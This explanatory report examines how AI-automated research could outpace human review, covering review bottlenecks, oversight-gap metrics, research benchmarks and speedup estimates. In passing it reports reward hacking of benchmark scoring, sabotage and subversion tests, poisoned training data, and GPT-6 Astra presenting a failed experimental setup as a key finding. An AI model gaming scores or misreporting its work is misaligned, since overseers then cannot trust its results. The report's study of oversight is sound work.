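# Indicators that automated AI research is outpacing human review

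## What it means for AI research to outpace human review

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use their AI models to help build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and analyse results, and staff check part of the output. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. It can be as limited as a model suggesting ideas to a researcher, or as extensive as teams of agents (models that use tools and work through long tasks on their own) taking a project from idea to result. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had by May of that year written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase.

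An error or act of sabotage in automated AI research can pass into the next model, and staff can stop it only if they notice it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. In the resulting report, *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) expected highly automated research to produce fewer outputs that people can read and to leave less time for reading them. Automation speeds up the work, and competition gives companies a reason to keep it fast.

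### Building a model and checking the work

The research group Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers about their daily work, which *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. The researchers spent relatively little time thinking of hypotheses and far more coding and debugging, even the senior people who also planned and managed. AI took over this engineering work first, so researchers no longer do the work through which they got to know their own systems.

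*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) splits the loop into four stages, and a reviewer has a different job at each.

Research starts with choosing ideas, such as a new training technique or a guess about why a model behaves oddly. At this stage, a reviewer asks whether the question matters and whether the planned experiment could answer it and is worth the computing time. The largest decisions, such as launching a training run, usually need someone's approval.

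Next, a person or a model designs the experiment and writes the code. Programmers submit code as pull requests, which are sets of edits that a colleague reviews before they are merged into the shared codebase. The reviewer looks for bugs and security holes and checks that the edits match their description. This is hard with research code because a bug may not cause a crash. One of Owen's interviewees described code that threw no error but gave mathematically wrong results.

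The experiment then runs, sometimes across many machines, and whoever monitors it may restart it or change settings during the run. A reviewer reads the logs to see what happened and whether those interventions made sense.

Finally, the reviewer checks the results by comparing the analysis with the data. Another of Owen's interviewees explained that when an agent tries a method from a paper and reports failure, the reviewer can't tell from the report alone whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake.

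### Three ways for review to fall behind

The simplest way for AI research to outpace human review is to produce more changes than anyone can read. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe a case from outside the AI companies in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. The two Purdue University researchers gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, mostly in optimisation theory and physical science. They supplied no scientific ideas and told the agents not to stop. Within the first day of one run, the agents had written more notes than the pair could read in a week. After a few weeks, the output came to 45 potential papers, produced with one machine and $800 a month in subscriptions. The pair estimated that a full review, which they had not yet done, would take them months.

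Reviewers can also keep up with the number of changes by reading each one less carefully. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports customers saying that many pull requests are skimmed rather than read closely. At Anthropic, only 16% of pull requests received substantive review comments before the company introduced an automated reviewer. This is a product announcement, and some changes may have received no comments because they were good. Hasty review is hard to detect from outside because the records show the same approval whether a reviewer skimmed a change or studied it.

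Finally, a change can be too hard to understand, however long the reviewer has. Chan and colleagues give two reasons to expect this: automated research may rely on unfamiliar mathematics, and people who no longer work hands-on lose the detailed knowledge that helped them spot errors. There are early signs of this loss of knowledge. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that the team behind it says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, and respondents may understand the changes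 better or worse than their confidence suggests.

It is useful to distinguish the three problems because their remedies differ. Hiring reviewers helps with volume. A minimum reading time reduces haste but lengthens the queue. Neither does much when reviewers cannot follow a change, where the options are smaller changes, better explanations or better-trained reviewers.

Some engineers would rather remove people from code review altogether. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that a person reading edits on a screen is poorly suited to catching errors in AI-written code, and that agents can serve every purpose of code review more cheaply. Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Practice is moving in the same direction. In Kerner's report,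 47% of respondents say their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, while 14% report clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

The case for relying on AI reviewers may well hold for ordinary software. It is weaker when the AI systems themselves are in doubt, because a reviewing agent can share the blind spots or unwanted goals of the agent whose work it reviews. Gusev and Bernal Neira reduced that risk by having one company's model check the work of another's, but they still could not say how much of the output was sound.

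### An invented example

In this invented example, a company employs ten people to review the changes its AI systems produce. Each change takes 12 minutes to read, so one reviewer can read 40 in an eight-hour day and all ten can read 400. The AI systems produce 300 changes a day at the start, and their output doubles every four months.

| Month | Changes per day | Share read, at 12 minutes each | Minutes per change, if reviewers read everything |
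|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100% | 16 |
| 4 | 600 | 67% | 8 |
| 8 | 1,200 | 33% | 4 |
| 12 | 2,400 | 17% | 2 |

After about seven weeks, output exceeds what the ten reviewers can read at 12 minutes per change. The company then has to reduce coverage, reading time, or both. It can keep the reading time at 12 minutes and let coverage fall to 17% by the end of the year, or it can have someone open every change and let the reading time fall to two minutes. It can also combine the two, for example by reviewing half the changes for four minutes each. The reviewers have 4,800 minutes a day between them, so coverage multiplied by minutes per change can never exceed 4,800 divided by the number of changes that day.

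Review coverage is the share of AI-produced changes that a person has examined before they take effect, for a stated way of counting changes and a stated standard of examination. The last condition matters most here. A company that skims everything can report 100% coverage in month 12, the same figure as in month 0, although each change now gets a sixth of the intended attention. A coverage figure without a reading time, or some other test of quality, misses this entirely. (Actual counts of reviewed changes come later, with the share of changes that people review.)

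The table also depends on 12 minutes being enough to review a change properly. If changes become more complex and a proper review takes 24 minutes, the reviewers can handle only 200 a day, too few to keep up even in month 0. If they cannot understand a change at all, both columns can look fine even though nobody has checked the work.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose the invented company refuses both compromises and merges nothing until someone has read it for the full 12 minutes. It then merges 400 changes a day, however many its AI systems write. With 21 working days in a month, about 155,000 changes would be waiting at the end of the year, and reading them would take roughly a year and a half.

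This is a case of Amdahl's law, which the forum post *AI's most important number has never been measured* traces to a four-page paper of 1967 on parallel processors. Let *f* be the share of the original working time that nobody can speed up, and let everything else become *s* times faster. The whole process then speeds up by

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

The overall speedup stays below 1/*f*, however large *s* becomes. The limit is four times if a quarter of the work keeps its old pace, and ten times if a tenth does. If a team spends a tenth of its time on review and all its other work becomes ten times faster, the team speeds up 5.3 times overall, and review then fills just over half of its time. If the other work becomes a hundred times faster, the overall speedup is 9.2 times, and review takes up 92% of the time.

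Anthropic says this has already happened there, with human code review becoming a new bottleneck as staff produced more code. In Kerner's report, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds the same idea into a model of people working with AI. A task consists of many small decisions, and some fraction of them is new to the agent and needs human judgement. That fraction corresponds to *f*. Because the effort of specifying, checking and correcting the work grows with the size of the task, Liang finds no smooth regime in which human effort grows more slowly than the task.

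Some forecasters find this bottleneck reassuring. In one of the scenarios that Toner and colleagues set out, AI automates coding and experiments, but other activities resist automation, and progress stays manageable with people closely involved. But review is an unreliable bottleneck, because a company short of reviewers can choose to merge changes without them, while a company short of chips has to wait. As long as the company insists on full review, changes wait in a queue and research cannot outpace review. Research starts to outpace review when the company accepts changes that reviewers have not read, have only partly read, or do not understand, and the temptation to do this grows with the queue.

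Labour uplift is how many times more research work a person gets done with AI than without it. Progress speedup is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period. Amdahl's law also explains why a large labour uplift can go with a much smaller progress speedup. For example, a researcher may write code four times as fast with AI and still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

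An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long the tasks take humans. A capabilities index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into a single score, so that researchers can compare models from different dates. Epoch AI publishes one, the ECI, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. Generation cycle time is the time from one model generation to the next, measured between stated events such as first internal use or public release.

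### The oversight gap

Keeping research under control takes more than reading changes. Chan and colleagues, who work mainly at the research organisation GovAI, define oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much people actually provide, which can fall short of capacity because oversight costs money or because someone neglects it. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

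In month 12, the invented company needs 480 hours of reading a day if 12 minutes per change is the right standard. Its reviewers have 80 hours of capacity. If they spend half of each day on other work, they read for only 40 hours, which leaves a gap of 440. The standard is the weak point in this calculation, because companies, governments and the public will disagree about how much oversight is worthwhile. Chan and colleagues avoid this dispute by tracking changes in demand instead of its absolute level, so their framework can show whether the gap is growing but not how large a gap is acceptable.

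Automation could narrow the gap between AI research and human review. Researchers who no longer write routine code have time to check the work of others. AI agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. AI tools may do some of the checking better or more cheaply than people, and more capable systems may make fewer errors.

The reasons to expect a wider gap are at least as concrete. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour than people do. They may also err more often, because they lack ability, were trained on poisoned data or game the measure of success. A company that needs fewer researchers may employ fewer, which leaves fewer people able to check the work. In the extreme case, a handful of staff would make the decisions about dangerous capabilities. If progress accelerates, each decision also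 has higher stakes and there is less time to make it carefully. Researchers may spend the time that automation frees on making models more capable, which raises the demand for review again.

Argument alone will not settle whether AI research is outpacing human review, so Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to find out. Experimental metrics come from controlled tests of AI systems, survey metrics from questions to staff, operational metrics from records of daily research, and organisational metrics from a company's structure, spending and rules.

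| Type | Metric | Extent of automation | Speed of AI progress | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. AI performance on research tasks | yes | yes | – |
| | 2. AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | yes | yes | demand |
| | 3. Tests of whether oversight catches planted sabotage | – | – | capacity |
| | 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | – | – | demand |
| | 5. Fall in computing power needed for a given performance | yes | yes | – |
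| Survey | 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | yes | yes | capacity |
| | 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | yes | – | achieved, demand |
| Operational | 8. How researchers spend their time | yes | – | achieved |
| | 9. Defects in AI outputs, by level of oversight | – | – | achieved, demand |
| | 10. Incidents of AI subverting research | – | – | demand |
| Organisational | 11. Number and performance of researchers | yes | yes | capacity, achieved |
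| | 12. Division of computing power between activities | yes | – | – |
| | 13. Computing's share of research spending | yes | – | – |
| | 14. Lists of what AI may do without approval | yes | – | demand |

Five of the metrics concern the speed of progress and ten concern some part of oversight, but only the ninth tracks the gap directly. A company samples AI outputs such as pull requests, data analyses and monitoring logs. For each output, it records whether and how a person reviewed the work, how much AI assisted the review, and which defects turned up, when, and how serious they were. More defects at the same level of oversight suggest that the demand for oversight is rising. Chan and colleagues expect this metric to take the most effort of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies. It also depends on someone finding the defects, and checks designed around human mistakes may miss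 those an AI system makes.

None of the 14 assesses what reviewers understand, although understanding is half of the definition of oversight. Headcount and seniority are only indirect proxies for understanding. A comprehension audit would test it directly by having the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to an auditor without AI help.

### Early signs, late signs and tripwires

A leading indicator changes before the condition it warns of begins, and a lagging indicator changes only afterward. Benchmarks of research tasks tend to be leading indicators, because a model has to be able to do a job before a company gives it that job. Toner and colleagues class evidence from inside companies, such as spending and hiring, as lagging. Hiring may lag by a long time, because if AI takes over research quickly, a company may sideline its researchers well before it changes how many it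 employs.

Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics lag, so there may be little room left to act once the metrics show a problem. Benchmarks give earlier but vaguer warning, because nobody can convert a score into a date when research will be fully automated. Both groups also worry that bottlenecks could hide an approaching speedup. If AI does nearly all of the work but a single human activity, such as setting the direction of research, holds back progress, automating that activity could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing most of the metrics.

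In the invented company, reading time per change is an early sign. It drops in the second month, as soon as output passes 400 changes a day and the reviewers start to hurry. Missed defects are a late sign, because a faulty change has to be merged and cause trouble before someone can trace the problem back to it. With a faulty research result, that may take until long after publication.

A tripwire is an indicator value, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to take a stated action. Several AI companies already treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic notes that a credible pause in AI development would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A tripwire inside a single company needs the same three things. The invented company might rule that if average reading time falls below six minutes, its head of engineering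 stops all merges to the training code until the average is back above ten, with an outside auditor checking the figures. If its reviewers opened every change, this tripwire would trip in the sixth month, but one set at 90% coverage would never trip.

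## Benchmarks of AI systems doing research work

Scores on benchmarks of research tasks tend to change early, so a company could use them to tell when AI is about to produce more work than people can review. Their usefulness for this depends on each benchmark's tasks and scoring rules.

### RE-Bench and related benchmarks

In November 2024 Wijk and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems. Each problem comes with starting code, a computer with graphics chips and a score to improve. Participants have to:

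- make a program that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing its results
- write faster code for one calculation on a graphics chip
- repair a language model that has a scrambled input layer
- predict from small training runs how best to spend a much larger computing budget
- build a language model that never uses division or exponentiation
- train the small model GPT-2 to answer questions, using trial and error
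- write a program that gets an older model to solve contest problems in the programming language Rust

For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. To put all seven problems on one scale, Wijk and colleagues gave the starting code a score of 0 and a strong reference solution a score of 1:

normalised score = (score reached − starting score) / (reference score − starting score).

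If the starting code scores 40 and the reference solution 60, an attempt that reaches 55 gets a normalized score of 0.75, and one that beats the reference gets more than 1. The experts scored above zero in 82% of their attempts and matched or beat the reference in 24%.

Whether agents or people did better depended on the time allowed. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, not one long attempt by a single person. Agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, which helped most when time was short, but they gained less from extra hours.

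In 2024, people still had a clear advantage on longer research problems, but that comparison is now mainly of historical interest. METR now uses RE-Bench tasks as part of a larger suite for measuring time horizons. In May 2026, it put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, twice the length of an expert's attempt at RE-Bench.

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, tests agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. An agent earns a medal if its entry would have ranked high enough among the human ones, and the best system at the time earned one in about 17% of the competitions. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024. Anthropic reports that fifteen months later they scored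 about as high as the benchmark allows.

PaperBench (OpenAI, 2025) is harder because the agent gets only the paper and has to write the code itself. OpenAI split the replication of 20 papers into 8,316 items that could be graded separately. Expert grading took tens of hours per paper, so OpenAI had a language model do it instead. This is a rare published figure for the human time needed to check AI research, and PaperBench reports it only as a reason to automate the grading.

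### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks in its suite. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve for the chance of success at each task length. The curve has the form

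*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the point at which the curve crosses one half.

The following invented suite has 34 tasks, and each agent tries each task once.

| Human time per task | Number of tasks | Weaker agent solves | Stronger agent solves |
|---|---|---|---|
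| 15 minutes | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The best-fitting curve gives the weaker agent a 50% horizon of about 1 hour 50 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, is 36 minutes. The stronger agent has a 50% horizon of about 15 hours. If it had solved one more of the four longest tasks, the estimate would be 32 hours. If it had solved every task in the suite, the curve would never fall to 50%, so there would be no estimate.

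METR's real task suite has a saturation problem. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to a progress report by METR (2026). In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Within weeks the new suite was nearly saturated too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. The interval for Mythos Preview ran from about 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

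Creating new long tasks is expensive. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, not including task design or failed attempts.

In November 2026, METR extended the measure by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This figure is second-hand and has no uncertainty interval. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months.

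The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may rest on a few attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time could also change if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

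Some doublings of an AI system's time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons was less impressive than it looks, and recent growth was harder to achieve.

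A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. The horizon also does not mean that an agent can replace an employee for two days, because METR's tasks are self-contained and its human testers have not seen them before. Their times are closer to those of a new contractor than to those of someone who knows the project. Horizons also vary widely with the kind of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

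An agent's time horizon gives a reviewer little help in deciding which results to distrust. In an example from METR, an agent based on GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A reviewer who knows only the horizon would have to check the work to tell which group a task belongs to.

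### Anthropic's controlled tests

Anthropic published three tests in June 2026 that come closer to the daily work of an AI company. In one, which the company repeats with every model release, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

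Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs do not become 52 times faster. The increase from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup is more informative, because each model had the same task. The comparison with people is weaker, because it covers only the time a person needs to reach a 4-fold speedup, not how far the person could get in a month. Code that runs 52 times faster may look very different from the original, and Anthropic does not report how long an engineer would need to understand it well enough to review it.

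Another test measured how well models choose the next research step. Anthropic searched real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It selected 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

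The 64% comes only from moments at which a person had chosen badly, so it does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. To check the judge for bias, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. Pooling the two sets would give Mythos Preview roughly 42%, if the 20% applies to it. That mix of good and bad moments is arbitrary, but the drop from 64% shows how much the selection matters. With 129 cases, each percentage also has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

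In the most ambitious test, agents ran a safety research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score, which resembles RE-Bench's, is the share recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, recovering half of the gap would mean reaching 70%. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

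The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A reviewer who saw only that it closed 97% of the gap in the experiment would miss this limitation. Anthropic does not report how long its staff took to check the agents' 800 hours of work. That time would be better evidence of whether human review can keep up than the 97% result.

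### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Anthropic's tests all have a clear goal and a score that a computer can calculate or a model can judge. Epoch AI instead graded AI systems by hand on work that its own staff do. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a list of what Epoch would expect from an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to hand the task over to the model.

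In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The paper stresses that this does not mean AI is two-thirds of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement.

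In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The result would have seemed plausible to someone reading the report, so a reviewer would have had to check the setup to find the mistake.

Hong (2026) reported the next round in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, no model met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also rated their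 own output above better work by people, which is a bad sign for companies that hope to replace human reviewers with AI.

This is a small test at one organisation, and Epoch studies AI rather than building it. Its staff also set the standard for judging whether AI could replace them. However, the test measures whether a professional would accept the work, which Anthropic's tests do not. The threshold can also change. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

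*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI systems can therefore produce a lot of research that still needs expert attention, which is a more immediate problem for reviewers than systems that do everything well.

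### Saturation, contamination and clean scoring

Benchmarks lose their value as warnings when models saturate them. CORE-Bench scores will barely rise however much better models become at reproducing results, and because the agents scored 97% on the safety project, the next generation can gain only three points on it. Models can also saturate a benchmark well below 100%, because some questions have wrong reference answers or no solution. Such defects are common. In October, Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one and found three flawed. There was too little published information to judge the other four.

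Even people who follow benchmark results closely get little warning of rapid progress. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It makes a model look more capable than it would be on new work. MLE-bench is exposed to contamination because Kaggle competitions are public and entrants often post their solutions. METR keeps some of its tasks private, but a company can still train for the test without having the questions. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that one of METR's task sources publishes a description of each task, and that an early version of the chart had only six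 tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. Most of those were cybersecurity contests, so a company could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training on such contests. It might do so without intending to cheat, since they are an obvious source of practice problems.

Agents can also raise their score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models and keyword searches, and several people then examine the suspicious runs. All the runs for a new model take about a day in theory, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks in practice, partly because software breaks and tasks need repair, and partly because people have to check the runs.

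As evidence about human review, these benchmarks are limited mainly because nearly all of them have clear scoring rules, such as whether a program passes its tests. AI companies can train models with the same kind of automatic check, which helps explain why scores on such tasks rise so quickly. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to verify automatically. Progress is therefore best documented on tasks where automatic checks can most easily replace human review, and there is much less evidence on choosing a research direction or interpreting an ambiguous result, where people are hardest to replace.

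Automatic checks can also pass work that a human reviewer would reject. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it used only algorithmic scoring.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures showing that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI does inside companies. He converts capabilities-index scores into an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon he derives from OpenAI's internal data, so the internal figure would be about 12 minutes.

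Part of that difference may come from the method. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, not a measurement by METR. Real requests can also include impossible ones. If one request in five were impossible at every length, no agent would succeed 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon would be zero regardless of its ability. Naam discusses this objection, but it doesn't undermine his general point that a benchmark horizon is a poor estimate of how much research a company has handed over.

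Benchmark scores are evidence of how much research AI agents could produce. The rise in time horizons and Anthropic's speed test make it plausible that agents could produce research faster than people can check it. But neither measures human review, and a company with very capable models could still review everything they produce, or use them very little.

### What a benchmark of review would record

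A benchmark that measured human review directly would start with a finished piece of AI research, which is where the other benchmarks end. A qualified person would review it, and the benchmark would record how long they took to reach a verdict and whether the verdict was right. To score the verdicts, the designers would need results with known defects. They could plant some, as in the sabotage tests that Chan and colleagues recommend, and collect genuine ones. GPT-6 Astra's report on its pilot experiment would make a good test item because the mistake was genuine and looked like a discovery.

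The benchmark should include failed work as well as successes, because reviewers have to read both. If checking a result takes *c* hours on average and a share *p* of results are sound, reviewers who always judge correctly spend *c*/*p* hours for each result they accept. With three-hour checks, each accepted result takes six hours of review at a 50% success rate and 3.75 hours at 80%. Better models can therefore reduce reviewers' workload as long as the number and difficulty of tasks stay the same. The workload grows if the company responds by giving agents more work, or longer tasks that take more time to check.

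Benchmark designers should also plot the time needed to check a task against the time a human needs to do it. A week-long project might take an hour to check if it ends in a program with good tests, but several days if it ends in a claim about why a model behaves as it does. Liang's model of human work with AI predicts that checking effort grows with the size of the task. METR's time horizons can't test this prediction because METR times people doing the work, not checking it.

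Two more measurements would make the results usable inside a company. The first is how long the agent took to produce each result. If an agent finishes a project every hour and each check takes three hours, keeping up with it takes three full-time reviewers. The second is how often reviewers give up without a verdict. Counting those cases as approvals or leaving them out would hide the work that people cannot understand.

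Such a benchmark need not take much human time by the standards of the field. If two reviewers each spent three hours on each of fifty results, the reviews would take 300 hours, less than a tenth of the time two people would need to each work through fifty 32-hour tasks.

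## Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI progress

Researchers estimate the progress speedup by comparing many models over several years, because a benchmark score shows only how capable one model is. On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. With some further assumptions, researchers can convert a figure like this into an estimate of labour uplift, which produces extra work that someone has to review.

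### Building an index and fitting two lines

Because single benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a trend over years, researchers use a capabilities index instead. They build it with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. In a version that Epoch AI uses, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

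*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *a* sets how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. Two models that never took the same test still end up on one scale, as long as other models took both tests.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and *a* = 0.1. A model at 140 on the index scores 50% on it, a model at 150 scores 73%, one at 160 scores 88% and one at 170 scores 95%. Each ten-point step adds less to the benchmark score, so errors in high scores affect the index more. An error of one percentage point shifts the index by 0.4 points for the model at 140 and by about two points for the model at 170.

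Epoch AI sets the scale of its index, the ECI, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Anthropic introduced a modified version, the AECI, in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on that model's abilities and risks. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, while most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Because only a few benchmarks and models link the two sets, AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

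To get a speedup from the index, researchers plot the models that set a new record, choose a break date, and fit one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it. Then they divide the slopes:

slope ratio = points per year after the break / points per year before the break.

Epoch AI looked for a break in the rate of progress using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record. It tried 5,000 possible dates and chose the one at which two connected lines fitted best, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85. When Epoch repeated the fit on random resamples of the data, the middle 90% of the ratios ran from 1.3 to 3.1. The break date ranged from March 2023 to August 2024, so even with four years of models, the method can place a break only to within about a year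 and a half.

The size of a point cancels out of the ratio, which still assumes that ten points represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. That is hard to establish. In Fithian's reanalysis of time horizons, equal steps on the usual scale were much easier at the bottom than higher up.

### The break date and Mythos Preview

Anthropic's first published slope ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of the three models before Mythos Preview the company used as the breakpoint. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the lowest and highest ratios.

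| Break at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The early slope hardly changes, but the late slope more than doubles, because the later break leaves it covering only the 61 days between the announcements of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The ratio therefore depends on when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, even if the score and the pace of research stay the same. An announcement 30 days later would have given a late slope of about 45 points a year and a ratio of 2.9, and one 30 days earlier would have given a ratio above eight.

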